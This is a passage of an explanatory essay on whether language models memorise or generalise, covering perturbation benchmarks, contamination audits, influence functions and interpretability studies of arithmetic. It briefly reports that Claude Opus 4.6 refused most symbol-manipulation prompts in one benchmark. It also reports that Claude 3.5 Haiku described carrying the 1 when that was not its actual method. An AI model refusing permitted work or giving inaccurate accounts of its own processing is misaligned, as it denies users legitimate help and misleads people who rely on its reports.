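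Simon and Newell admitted they couldn't explain how people come up with such representations. The decisive change in the unit distance problem was also one of representation, from points on a grid to members of ever larger number systems. Erdős had already made the first part of that change by using the theory of sums of squares, and the model took it further. Shankar credits the model with an original and ingenious idea, whereas Understanding AI says it applied existing ideas cleverly without developing new techniques. Both descriptions can be accurate, since combining known results in a way nobody had tried can be original.

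Human mathematicians also make discoveries by recombining known ideas. Litt mentions the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture, two well-known problems that mathematicians solved with short, clever arguments after long efforts by others. Even Guth and Katz's proof, which Gowers expects to need more hints, relied partly on a theorem from the 1940s about dividing several objects in half with a single cut. A definition of real mathematical thinking that excluded recombination would therefore exclude much of the best human work.

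Bloom suspects that some specialists will be a little disappointed by the result, because a counterexample doesn't provide the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Litt says that famous problems in his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, usually need new theory and not just a clever argument. In May 2026 he described AI's effect there as minimal but didn't expect that to last.

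The unit distance proof doesn't show that a model can build new theory. That would be a harder test than recombining known results, and few people could pass it. A model that only recombined known ideas would lack an ability that Guth and Katz have, but it would still be doing what most mathematicians do when they solve a problem.

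## Testing for retrieval by changing the problem

The proof about unit distances was very probably new, but most questions used to test language models have published answers, which may be in the models' training data. Researchers therefore change the questions. If a model succeeds by recalling stored answers, its accuracy should fall on new versions that are no harder than the originals.

That condition is hard to meet. A pupil who solves 3x + 5 = 20 but fails on 3.7x + 5.09 = 20.63 may know the method but have made a mistake with the decimals. Each kind of change researchers use can also make a problem harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

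| Change | Example | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers or names | 7x + 2 = 23 for 3x + 5 = 20 | the arithmetic |
| An irrelevant fact | some of the fruit is small | what the question seems to mean |
| A different rule | adding in base 9 | how much practice the solver has had |
| A question written after training | a new competition problem | the general level of difficulty |
| A case far from familiar ones | chess pieces on random squares | how hard the position is to analyse |

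### New numbers and irrelevant facts

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions, and tested 25 models. Most did worse on the new versions. Google's Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87% to 79.1%, and Microsoft's Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4%. GPT-4o scored about the same (95% and 94.9%), and o1-mini rose from 93% to 94.5%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models try to reproduce solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

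Chance could explain some of these falls, because there were only 100 original questions. A model that gets 87% of such questions right in the long run will often score 84% or 90% on a particular set of 100. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models, though not OpenAI's, using a statistical method that allows each template its own difficulty. Only 8 models' scores changed significantly. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining significant results.

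A hundred templates are too few to detect a small effect, so the other 12 models may also have lost a little accuracy. But the evidence is too weak to support a general claim about language models. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their results would not be significant under the assumptions some critics prefer.

Adding irrelevant facts lowered accuracy much more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On questions of this type, the extra fact lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

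These falls are too large to be chance, but they don't show that the models had memorised the original answers, since both models did well when only the names and numbers changed. The models seem to have used every number out of habit, like the pupils who worked out a captain's age from his sheep and goats. A solver may also subtract the five small kiwis because they assume small ones don't count. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't give the questions to people, so we don't know how many people would have subtracted the five.

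Later models cope better with altered problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested newer models on the 100 original problems from *GSM-Symbolic*. Distracting context made the performance of GPT-4o-mini collapse, but not that of o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered mathematics problems in 13 ways and reports that scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by much more for models with downloadable weights.

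In the same test, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but it had refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, but it is not evidence about memory. Some of the changes also made the text hard to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the words of a problem ran along a winding horizontal path, but 65% when the path was vertical. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 percentage points. Misspelt words break into unfamiliar tokens, so the model may have misread problems that it could otherwise solve.

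Changing only the numbers in a problem still affects how well smaller models do. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested models on versions of a puzzle that gives the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice. Models trained on the written reasoning of larger ones still did well on some versions and badly on others, but on average reasoning models clearly outperformed conventional ones.

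### Changing the rules

Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change the method for solving it. A counterfactual task changes one of the rules, so the usual answer becomes wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) devised 11 such tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, including addition in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 47 and 35, we start with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one nine and three, so we write 3 and carry 1. The next column is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 83 instead of the usual 82.

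When asked to work step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check whether GPT-4 had understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked it which number comes after a given one in base 9, and it was right 90% of the time. In another task, GPT-4 wrote programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. On the 53 problems where this made a difference, its success rate fell from 82.5% to 40.5%.

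GPT-4's results in other bases are better evidence that familiarity mattered. It scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, but only 56.5% in base 11. Base 16 needs more new digits than base 11, but programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so both probably appear more often than base 11 in the training data. If GPT-4 had used one general method of addition, its accuracy should have depended little on how common the base was.

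However, GPT-4 improved to 88.4% in base 9 after seeing 16 worked sums. There are 5,184 ways to pair two-digit numbers in base 9, so it can't have found most of the answers among the examples. Either it learned a method from them or they helped it use one it already had. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model. They expect that people could adapt to a new rule given enough time, but didn't test any people. Most adults would probably be slower in base 9 and make more mistakes at first.

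Models in 2025 could still fall back on the usual rule. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored 74.8% on ordinary questions but 41.2% on questions that contradicted familiar facts. In 2024, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, a larger reasoning model, was much better than earlier models at unusual versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. It still did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, so familiarity still mattered, though less than before.

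### New questions and known training data

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question written after its training ended. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write some 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, and checked that other people solved the old and new problems at similar rates. Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had memorised some of the old ones. The strongest models' scores fell little or not at all.

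Competitions provide new problems and human scores to compare against. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, which about one contestant in ten received. Olympiad officials graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its answers. The organisers try to exclude problems that are already known, so the systems are unlikely to have retrieved stored answers. They could still have relied on stored techniques, but contestants also rely on techniques they learned from years of practising on old problems.

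Researchers can also train a model themselves, so that they know everything in its training data. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained small networks to transform strings of letters and output the intermediate steps. One operation replaced each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns ABCD into NOPQ. Another moved the last letter to the front, which turns NOPQ into QNOP.

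The networks were almost perfect on combinations of operations from their training, but scored close to zero on new combinations and on strings of a different length. Sometimes the written steps looked right but the answer was wrong. A little more training on examples of a new combination quickly restored accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning can imitate patterns in the training data and fail on problems that don't fit them.

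The controlled training data makes the Arizona result unusually clear evidence about those networks, but they were tiny and trained on only a few operations. Lake and Baroni's network learned to recombine words after training on a long series of different artificial languages, although it too failed on longer outputs. Narrow training may therefore explain much of the Arizona result, and large models are trained on much more varied data.

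### Unfamiliar chess positions

There are about 10⁴³ legal chess positions, so a random one is almost certainly new to any model. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were opening positions that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of strong players' games. Another third came from ten random moves by each side, so they were new but still looked something like ordinary chess. The rest had the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

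The rules are the same in every position, so the researchers counted how often each model proposed an illegal move.

| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings. The share of moves that were illegal rose from 0.2% in known openings to 51.6% on random squares for Gemini, and from 2.2% to 72% for Claude. Excluding answers that hit a length limit lowers Claude's 72% to 54.3%.

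Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence that models fail to apply the rules reliably in unfamiliar positions. But random placement also left the side to move in check in 54% of positions, compared with 0.4% of the known openings. A player in check must get out of it, which rules out many otherwise legal moves. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning broke the rules almost only when in check, in 21.9% of those random positions compared with 0.9% of the others. Checks explain less of the errors by GPT-4o, whose rate of illegal moves still rose by 19 points between the second and third groups when the researchers left out positions with a check.

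The researchers also used the chess program Stockfish to measure how much each move worsened a player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, counting an illegal move as 1,000. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost about 12 per move in known openings and 299 on random squares. Leela Chess Zero never made an illegal move, but its average loss also varied between groups, from about 4 to 54, so some positions were evidently harder to play well even for a specialised program. No people played the 1,500 positions, and Pleiss and colleagues accept that this limits what they can conclude from move quality.

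They also suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised, because each 1,000 tokens of reasoning improved play by 22.5% in known openings but only 3.8% on random squares. The table does not fit this interpretation well. More reasoning removed every illegal move from the second group and about four fifths of those from the third, and memorised answers cannot explain that because these positions had never occurred.

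### Auditing a test for leaked questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 of its questions and flagged a question if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions, including 6 of the 9 from philosophy.

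A question's presence on the web doesn't prove that a model trained on it, or that the model would have got it wrong without that training. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination raised scores by about 4 percentage points. They calculated this by multiplying the reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by 0.4, rather than measuring it directly, so the estimate is no more reliable than the 0.4.

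They then had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other questions to describe things indirectly instead of naming them. The average score of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Qwen3-235B fell from 83.3% to 68.8%, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed. The models may have memorized the original wording, but indirect descriptions also add a reasoning step, and GPT-4o may have made some questions unclear. We can't tell how much of the drop came from memorization without having people answer both versions. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. That seems more likely to reflect a fault in how the researchers collected its answers than a lack of knowledge.

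In a third test, the models had to fill in a word removed from a question or give the exact wording of a wrong answer that had been removed. By the researchers' criteria, 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation. The researchers compared the results with random guessing, which would almost never produce the right word. But readers can often guess a missing word from its context, and if three options are "north", "south" and "east", the fourth is easy to guess. It would be better to compare the models' answers with those of people who have never seen the test.

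### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, several of whom had worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, and made the puzzles larger without changing the rules. The models solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the drop in accuracy. The researchers concluded that the models lack problem-solving abilities that generalise to greater complexity.

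A larger Tower of Hanoi uses the same method, but the solution is far longer. To move *n* discs, you first move the *n* − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then move the largest disc, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves,

M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1.

One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and in general *n* discs take 2^*n* − 1. Eight discs take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

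Suppose a solver knows the method and gets each move right with probability 0.999. The probability of a perfect solution is 0.77 for eight discs, 0.36 for ten and 0.02 for twelve. A score that counts only perfect solutions would collapse just because the solutions got longer, even though the solver used the same method with the same accuracy on each move.

Alex Lawsen raised a related objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply that he later described as partly a joke. At ten tokens per move, listing the moves for fifteen discs takes more than 300,000 tokens, but the models had room for only about 64,000. Lawsen also noted that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models failed them whatever they did. When he asked instead for a program to print the moves for fifteen discs, models could write one. This shows that they could express the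 method, but they may have retrieved the program, since it is a standard textbook exercise.

Models already failed at ten discs, where the list of moves takes only about 10,000 tokens, so lack of room can't explain all the failures. In another reply, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain repeated two of the puzzles. Reasoning models solved very large river crossings when given only solvable ones, but they still had trouble with about eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi, even when allowed to work in stages. The criticisms therefore invalidated some of Apple's evidence, but there was still a limit on how reliably those models carried out a long procedure.

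Lawrence Chan, who pointed out that people catch a ball by learned rules of thumb, objects to the conclusion more than to the data. He argues that any solver with limited time and computing power relies on such rules, which work in many cases and fail in others. On this view, failure on ten discs shows neither that success on five was rote memory nor that the solver had a fully general method. Adults who haven't learned the trick find even four discs difficult, and nobody concludes that they can't reason.

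### Giving people the same changes

Many of these studies report that models score lower on altered problems, then describe the drop as something that wouldn't happen to a person. That claim needs evidence from people. Suppose a model scores 92% on a set of questions and 81% on altered versions, while people who have seen neither set score 80% and 70%. Both lose about an eighth of their original score. The altered questions are probably just harder, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model memorised answers or differs from people.

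Even this comparison depends on the measure. The model's error rate more than doubled, from 8% to 19%, while people's rose by half, from 20% to 30%, so the model's errors grew more in relative terms. Researchers should therefore choose their measure before they see the results, and it helps to include a group of people whose original score is close to the model's.

Comparing people and models on the same problems can also provide evidence of a difference. People still did well with Lewis and Mitchell's altered alphabets, while GPT models did worse, so difficulty alone couldn't explain the models' decline.

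Sreejan Kumar and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2023). People and artificial agents uncovered the squares of a grid one at a time to find the red ones. In some grids, an abstract rule, such as symmetry, determined where the red squares were. The researchers then generated other grids that did not come from the rule but had closely matching statistics, such as which squares tended to be red together.

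People did better on the grids with a rule, while the agents usually did better on the statistically matched ones. These opposite results suggest that people and agents relied on different things, because if one set had simply been harder, both groups should have done worse on it. But the agents were neural networks trained only on this kind of task, so we can't infer from the result what a large language model would do, although researchers could test one with the same design.

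### What a fall can establish

When accuracy falls on altered questions, the earlier success must have depended on something the change removed, unless the fall is due to chance. Stored answers are one possible explanation, and the best one if the model understood the new instructions and people new to both versions find them equally hard. The wrong answers can also help identify the cause. A model that adds 47 and 35 in base 9 and gets 82 has added in base 10, whereas one that gets 73 has failed to carry. But a model that uses a familiar method by default may still be able to do the new task, as GPT-4's improvement after 16 examples shows.

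If accuracy doesn't fall on the altered questions, and those questions weren't in the training data, the model has generalised across that change instead of recalling answers to the originals. It may still fail after a different change. The result also doesn't show that the model solved the problems as a person would, since a stored formula works for new numbers too. If accuracy is close to 100% on both versions, the questions may be too easy to reveal a weakness.

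The exception about training data is hard to rule out because developers rarely publish the data, and these models train on much of the web. Wu and colleagues warn that text about their altered tasks may already have been online. Anyone can download the *GSM-Symbolic* questions, so the training data of a model trained since 2024 may include the altered versions as well as the originals. Searching for exact wording would miss a translation, a paraphrase or a forum post that explains the same solution with different numbers.

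"Outside the training data" can also mean either that a particular question is new or that the kind of question is new. The equation 4,817x + 2,093 = 61,964,981 has probably never appeared anywhere, but its form is common in algebra textbooks. A chess position with pieces on random squares is new, although the rules are not. Researchers can often make sure that a particular question is new, but whether it is a new kind of question depends on which similarities count. Without the training data, outsiders can only guess how close the nearest example was.

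## Tracing answers to training data and to mechanisms inside the model

A model that fails on altered questions may have memorised the originals, or it may lack some knowledge. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this ambiguity in its own tests of programming models. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to look for causes in the training data or inside the network.

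### A machine that answers from a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme example of why behaviour isn't enough to show intelligence. People can type only a finite number of texts in an hour, so a very large team could in principle list every hour-long conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the reply. After the person's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. The machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

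Block compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. The man's moves are excellent, but they aren't evidence that he plays chess well. Block claims only that some ways of producing good replies don't count as intelligent, not that a system must work as people do to be intelligent.

Nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. His argument requires only that the machine be logically possible.

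Freeborn notes that some critics call deep learning systems "blockheads", after Block's imagined machine that looks up every reply in a table of stored conversations. A language model can't literally be one, because a trillion weights can hold only a tiny fraction of such a table. But Block also suggested that a machine that did only as well as ordinary people, who get bored and misread things, might manage with far fewer stored conversations and a bag of tricks. A language model could similarly recall some answers and work out others, so researchers have to examine particular answers and abilities.

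### Training with and without an item

The most direct test for memorisation is to train some models with an item and others without it. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues turned this into a measure in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). For an item *x*,

mem(*x*) = (average score on *x* of models trained with *x*) − (average score on *x* of models trained without *x*).

Suppose the item is the equation 3x + 5 = 20 with its solution. Models trained on it solve the equation with probability 0.90, and models not trained on it solve it with probability 0.85. The difference is only 0.05, so training on this item hardly mattered. Now suppose the item is a stranger's phone number, and the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10. The difference is 0.80, so most of the success depended on having seen the number. Someone who tested only the models trained on the items would get 0.90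 in both cases.

Each average has to cover several models, because chance and the rest of the training data also affect each model. Zhang and colleagues' experiments used 400 models. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the texts with high scores were generally unusual, such as passages in capital letters, tables and multilingual text. This makes sense, because ordinary prose does little to help a model predict them. But the models were far smaller than GPT-3, and retraining a current commercial model hundreds of times would be too expensive for anyone.

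A low score also shows only that a model could do without one particular item, and the model may still depend on similar ones. If another web page contains the same equation written as 20 = 5 + 3x, models that were not trained on the first page may still recall the answer from the second. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how language models work, describes evidence for "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a text together from passages that partly overlap with it.

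### Why a high probability doesn't show memorisation

It is much cheaper to give a single model the beginning of a training text and see whether it assigns a high probability to the rest. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, object that the rest may simply be a common phrase. After "The murder was committed by", a model may continue with "John Doe" because English speakers often use that name as a placeholder. Write *p* for the beginning of a text and *s* for the rest. By Bayes' rule,

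P(*s* | *p*) = P(*s*) × P(*p* | *s*) / P(*p*).

The probability on the left, P(*s* | *p*), can be high because *s* is common in general, which makes P(*s*) large, or because *s* belongs with this particular beginning, which makes the remaining fraction large. Only the second suggests that the model memorised the text. The prior-aware measure therefore requires P(*s* | *p*) to be reasonably high and also divides it by P(*s*). Tiwari and colleagues estimate P(*s*) by averaging the probability of *s* after 5,000 beginnings drawn at random from the training data.

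For example, suppose a model gives a name a probability of 0.02 after its original beginning. If the average after random beginnings is 0.01, the ratio is only 2, so the beginning made little difference. If the average is 0.00001, the ratio is 2,000, and the model strongly connects the name with that beginning.

When Tiwari and colleagues applied the measure to models from the Llama and OPT families, between 55% and 90% of the texts that earlier methods would count as memorised failed the stricter test. Even in a collection of texts that each occur only once in the training data, about 40% failed. The phrase "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" had a ratio of 3, while "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358. In a small experiment with 50 texts, the ratio correlated at 0.71 with the result of retraining models without each text, so it is a useful but inexact substitute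 for retraining. The result also depends on where researchers set the threshold, and Tiwari and colleagues haven't adapted the measure to models trained further after pretraining.

Failing this test doesn't show that the model generalised. Jaworski was a real prosecutor in the Watergate affair, and a model could only have learned his name from texts that mention him. It may have memorised the name from hundreds of documents, none of which was necessary by itself. The measure is good at finding texts that a model ties to one context, but it is less useful for explaining how the model came to produce other texts.

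### Estimating the influence of a document

Influence methods estimate how a model's answer would change if a document were missing from the training data, without retraining the model. They use gradients, which are lists with one number for each weight, showing how fast the error on a text would change if that weight changed slightly. If the same small changes to the weights would reduce the error on both a training document and an answer, training on the document probably made the answer more likely.

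Suppose a network has two weights. The gradient is (2, 1) for the answer, (1, 2) for document A, and (−1, 1) for document B. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 for A and 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1 for B. So A seems to have made the answer more likely and B less likely. But the rest of the training data may hold some weights in place more firmly than others. If it holds the first weight four times as firmly as the second, we should divide the first product by 4. That gives 2.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so B now appears to have made the answer slightly more likely.

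With more weights, the calculation for a document *z* and an answer *q* is

I(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

Here ∇L is a gradient of the error. The Hessian, H, describes how the error curves as the weights change, and multiplying by its inverse corresponds to dividing by 4 in the example. For a network with billions of weights, H is far too large to compute, so researchers use approximations, and different approximations can rank the documents differently.

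### Facts and procedures in the training data

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applies these methods to reasoning in the most detail. The researchers ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the world's tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations like 3x + 5 = 20.

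The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, they contained the answer twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, a search found answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents, so the mathematical result wasn't just due to answers missing from the 5 million documents.

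The influential documents for mathematics questions often showed how to do the same calculation with other numbers. For example, the slope of a line through (1, 2) and (4, 11) is (11 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 3. For all 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics that showed how to find a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas the influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to the next. Questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning mostly didn't share influential documents, so similar wording can't explain most of this overlap.

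Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to these questions is unlike retrieval. That is true if retrieval means recalling the answer, but the models may still have recalled a procedure and filled in the numbers, like a pupil using a schema. The models generalised to new numbers, but the study doesn't show that they could have worked out the formula themselves.

The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the most influential ones may have been elsewhere. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the documents that ranked highly were so relevant. The researchers also ignored the models' later training and considered only some of the network's weights. For the larger model, the top documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts, although if a model relies on general knowledge, the influence might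 be expected to be spread over more documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but that the result could also be noise.

### How reliable influence estimates are

The influence formula assumes that training has reached the point where no small change in the weights would lower the error, but training of large networks usually stops before that. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that the methods performed poorly in most of its tests. But when Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from the data for a model's later training and retrained it, the model's accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

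Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter check in *Under the Influence*, using small GPT-2-style models. They compared models trained with and without every sentence that contained a certain fact or grammatical construction, such as the reflexive pronoun in "The boy hurt himself", so they could confirm that the models had learned it from those sentences. They then tested whether influence methods could find the same sentences. The highly ranked sentences were relevant on average, but often didn't contain the fact or construction itself.

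How well a method appears to work also depends on the test. In some earlier tests, an ordinary word search found the source of a fact better than influence methods did, because the question and the source shared words. When *DATE-LM* (2025) removed this advantage by consistently corrupting the answers, the influence methods did better. Checking influence estimates by retraining is slow. It took about 5,700 GPU hours for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar.

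These problems make any single ranking doubtful. They cast less doubt on the contrast between facts and mathematics, because Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both, and random errors would be more likely to hide a difference than to create one. But the errors may not be random, since Sindlinger and colleagues found that accuracy depends on what the methods are used to detect.

Researchers can avoid the estimates by controlling the training data. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the data, and models trained on the rest could still handle the construction because they had learned from related phrases. The same year, Oba and colleagues added invented words to training texts and found that models learned how to use them from direct examples but not from indirect evidence. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract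 procedures before giving them ordinary text, and found that this improved what they later learned from language, code and mathematics. This supports the idea that models can learn procedures separately from particular facts, but it doesn't show which procedure a model uses for a given problem.

### Addition on a clock

Researchers have to examine the network's internal computations to find the procedure. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues did this with a small network trained on addition modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, few enough for a network to store every answer. They trained the network on about 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

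At first, the network got the training pairs right and failed on the rest, as a stored table would. The researchers kept training it, with a penalty on large weights. Much later, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

The network had learned to add by rotation. Imagine a hand on the clock that makes 100/113 of a full turn and then another 50/113. It has made one full turn and 37/113 of another, so it points to 37. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of such an angle and combines them with the rule

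cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

along with a similar rule for sines. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the hand. The correct answer gets 1, the highest possible score.

On this clock, however, 38 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. The network therefore uses several clocks whose hands move at different speeds. If the hand moves 52 places instead of one for each number, 38 scores −0.97. Adding the scores from all the clocks gives the correct answer clearly the highest total.

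When Nanda's group removed the rotations from the network's calculation, its accuracy fell sharply. When they kept the rotations and removed the rest, the network did at least as well on unseen pairs as before. They also found that the rotations had developed gradually, well before the sudden improvement. For a time the network had both the stored answers and the general method, and the improvement came as the penalty on large weights removed the stored answers.

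The final procedure is an algorithm because it applies the same steps to every pair. It is narrow because the network has no representation of the number 113 or anything above it, and nobody would expect it to add on a clock of a different size without more training. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that changing some details of the network could lead it to learn a different procedure for the same problem.

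A network's design therefore doesn't settle whether it stores answers or generalises. Freeborn describes a 2017 experiment in which networks learned random labels, which they could do only by memorising, although networks of the same kind generalised well from real labels. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) found that enlarging the training set was enough to shift image generators from mostly reproducing their training images to mostly producing new ones. Larger networks needed more images to make this shift.

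### Partial rules in language models

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several general-purpose language models, including Llama 3, answer short arithmetic questions. They found many units inside the models that each apply a partial rule. One might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when a number in the question ends in a certain digit. Each unit raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the model gives the answer with the highest total score.

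Three such rules can be enough to find 47 + 35. If the answer lies between 70 and 100 and ends in 2, it must be 72, 82 or 92. If it also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, it must be 82. When Nikankin's group disabled the units whose rules applied to a question, accuracy fell much more than when they disabled the same number of other units.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a reliable algorithm or a table of memorised answers. These heuristics can combine to solve sums that were never in the training data. But the right answer is not guaranteed to get the highest score, and the model will make mistakes where too few heuristics apply.

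In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The researchers replaced parts of the network with more readable units called features, which each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and traced how the features affected one another. One path estimated that the answer was near 92, while the other calculated that it ended in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Any ten consecutive numbers include just one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate was enough to pick out 95.

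This method of addition is partly a table, because the last-digit features work much like entries in a table of single-digit sums. A hundred entries cover every pair of last digits, and with an estimate of the sum's size they are enough for all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. The estimate is a heuristic, and the way the two parts combine is closer to an algorithm. The same last-digit features were also active when the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number, without being asked for a sum, so they responded to the same addition whatever the numbers stood for.

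The evidence for this account is incomplete. Anthropic's substitute doesn't reproduce everything the original network does, and the researchers said they gained a satisfying understanding of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also several generations old, and it answered without writing out its working. A model that does write out its working can use the school method, one column at a time.

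### How people add

People also use a mixture of methods. To add 36 and 59, one person may carry the 1, as taught at school, while another adds 60 to 36 and subtracts 1. In a 1996 study by Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues, adults said they remembered the answer to about 70% of single-digit sums and worked out the rest by counting up or starting from a sum they knew. The school method is an algorithm that uses these remembered sums as a lookup table.

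We know less about how people combine these methods than about how the clock network adds, because nobody can switch off selected parts of a person's brain in the middle of a sum. Psychologists rely on response times, mistakes and what people report. Those reports may be wrong, so LeFevre's participants may have recalled more or fewer answers from memory than they said. Similarly, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, which isn't what the researchers saw inside it.

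The clearest difference is that few people would add two numbers as Claude does, by estimating the sum, separately working out its last digit, and combining the two. But this may not be a difference in kind, because more training or a different network might change Claude's method, as happened on the 113-hour clock.

### Predictions as sums over training examples

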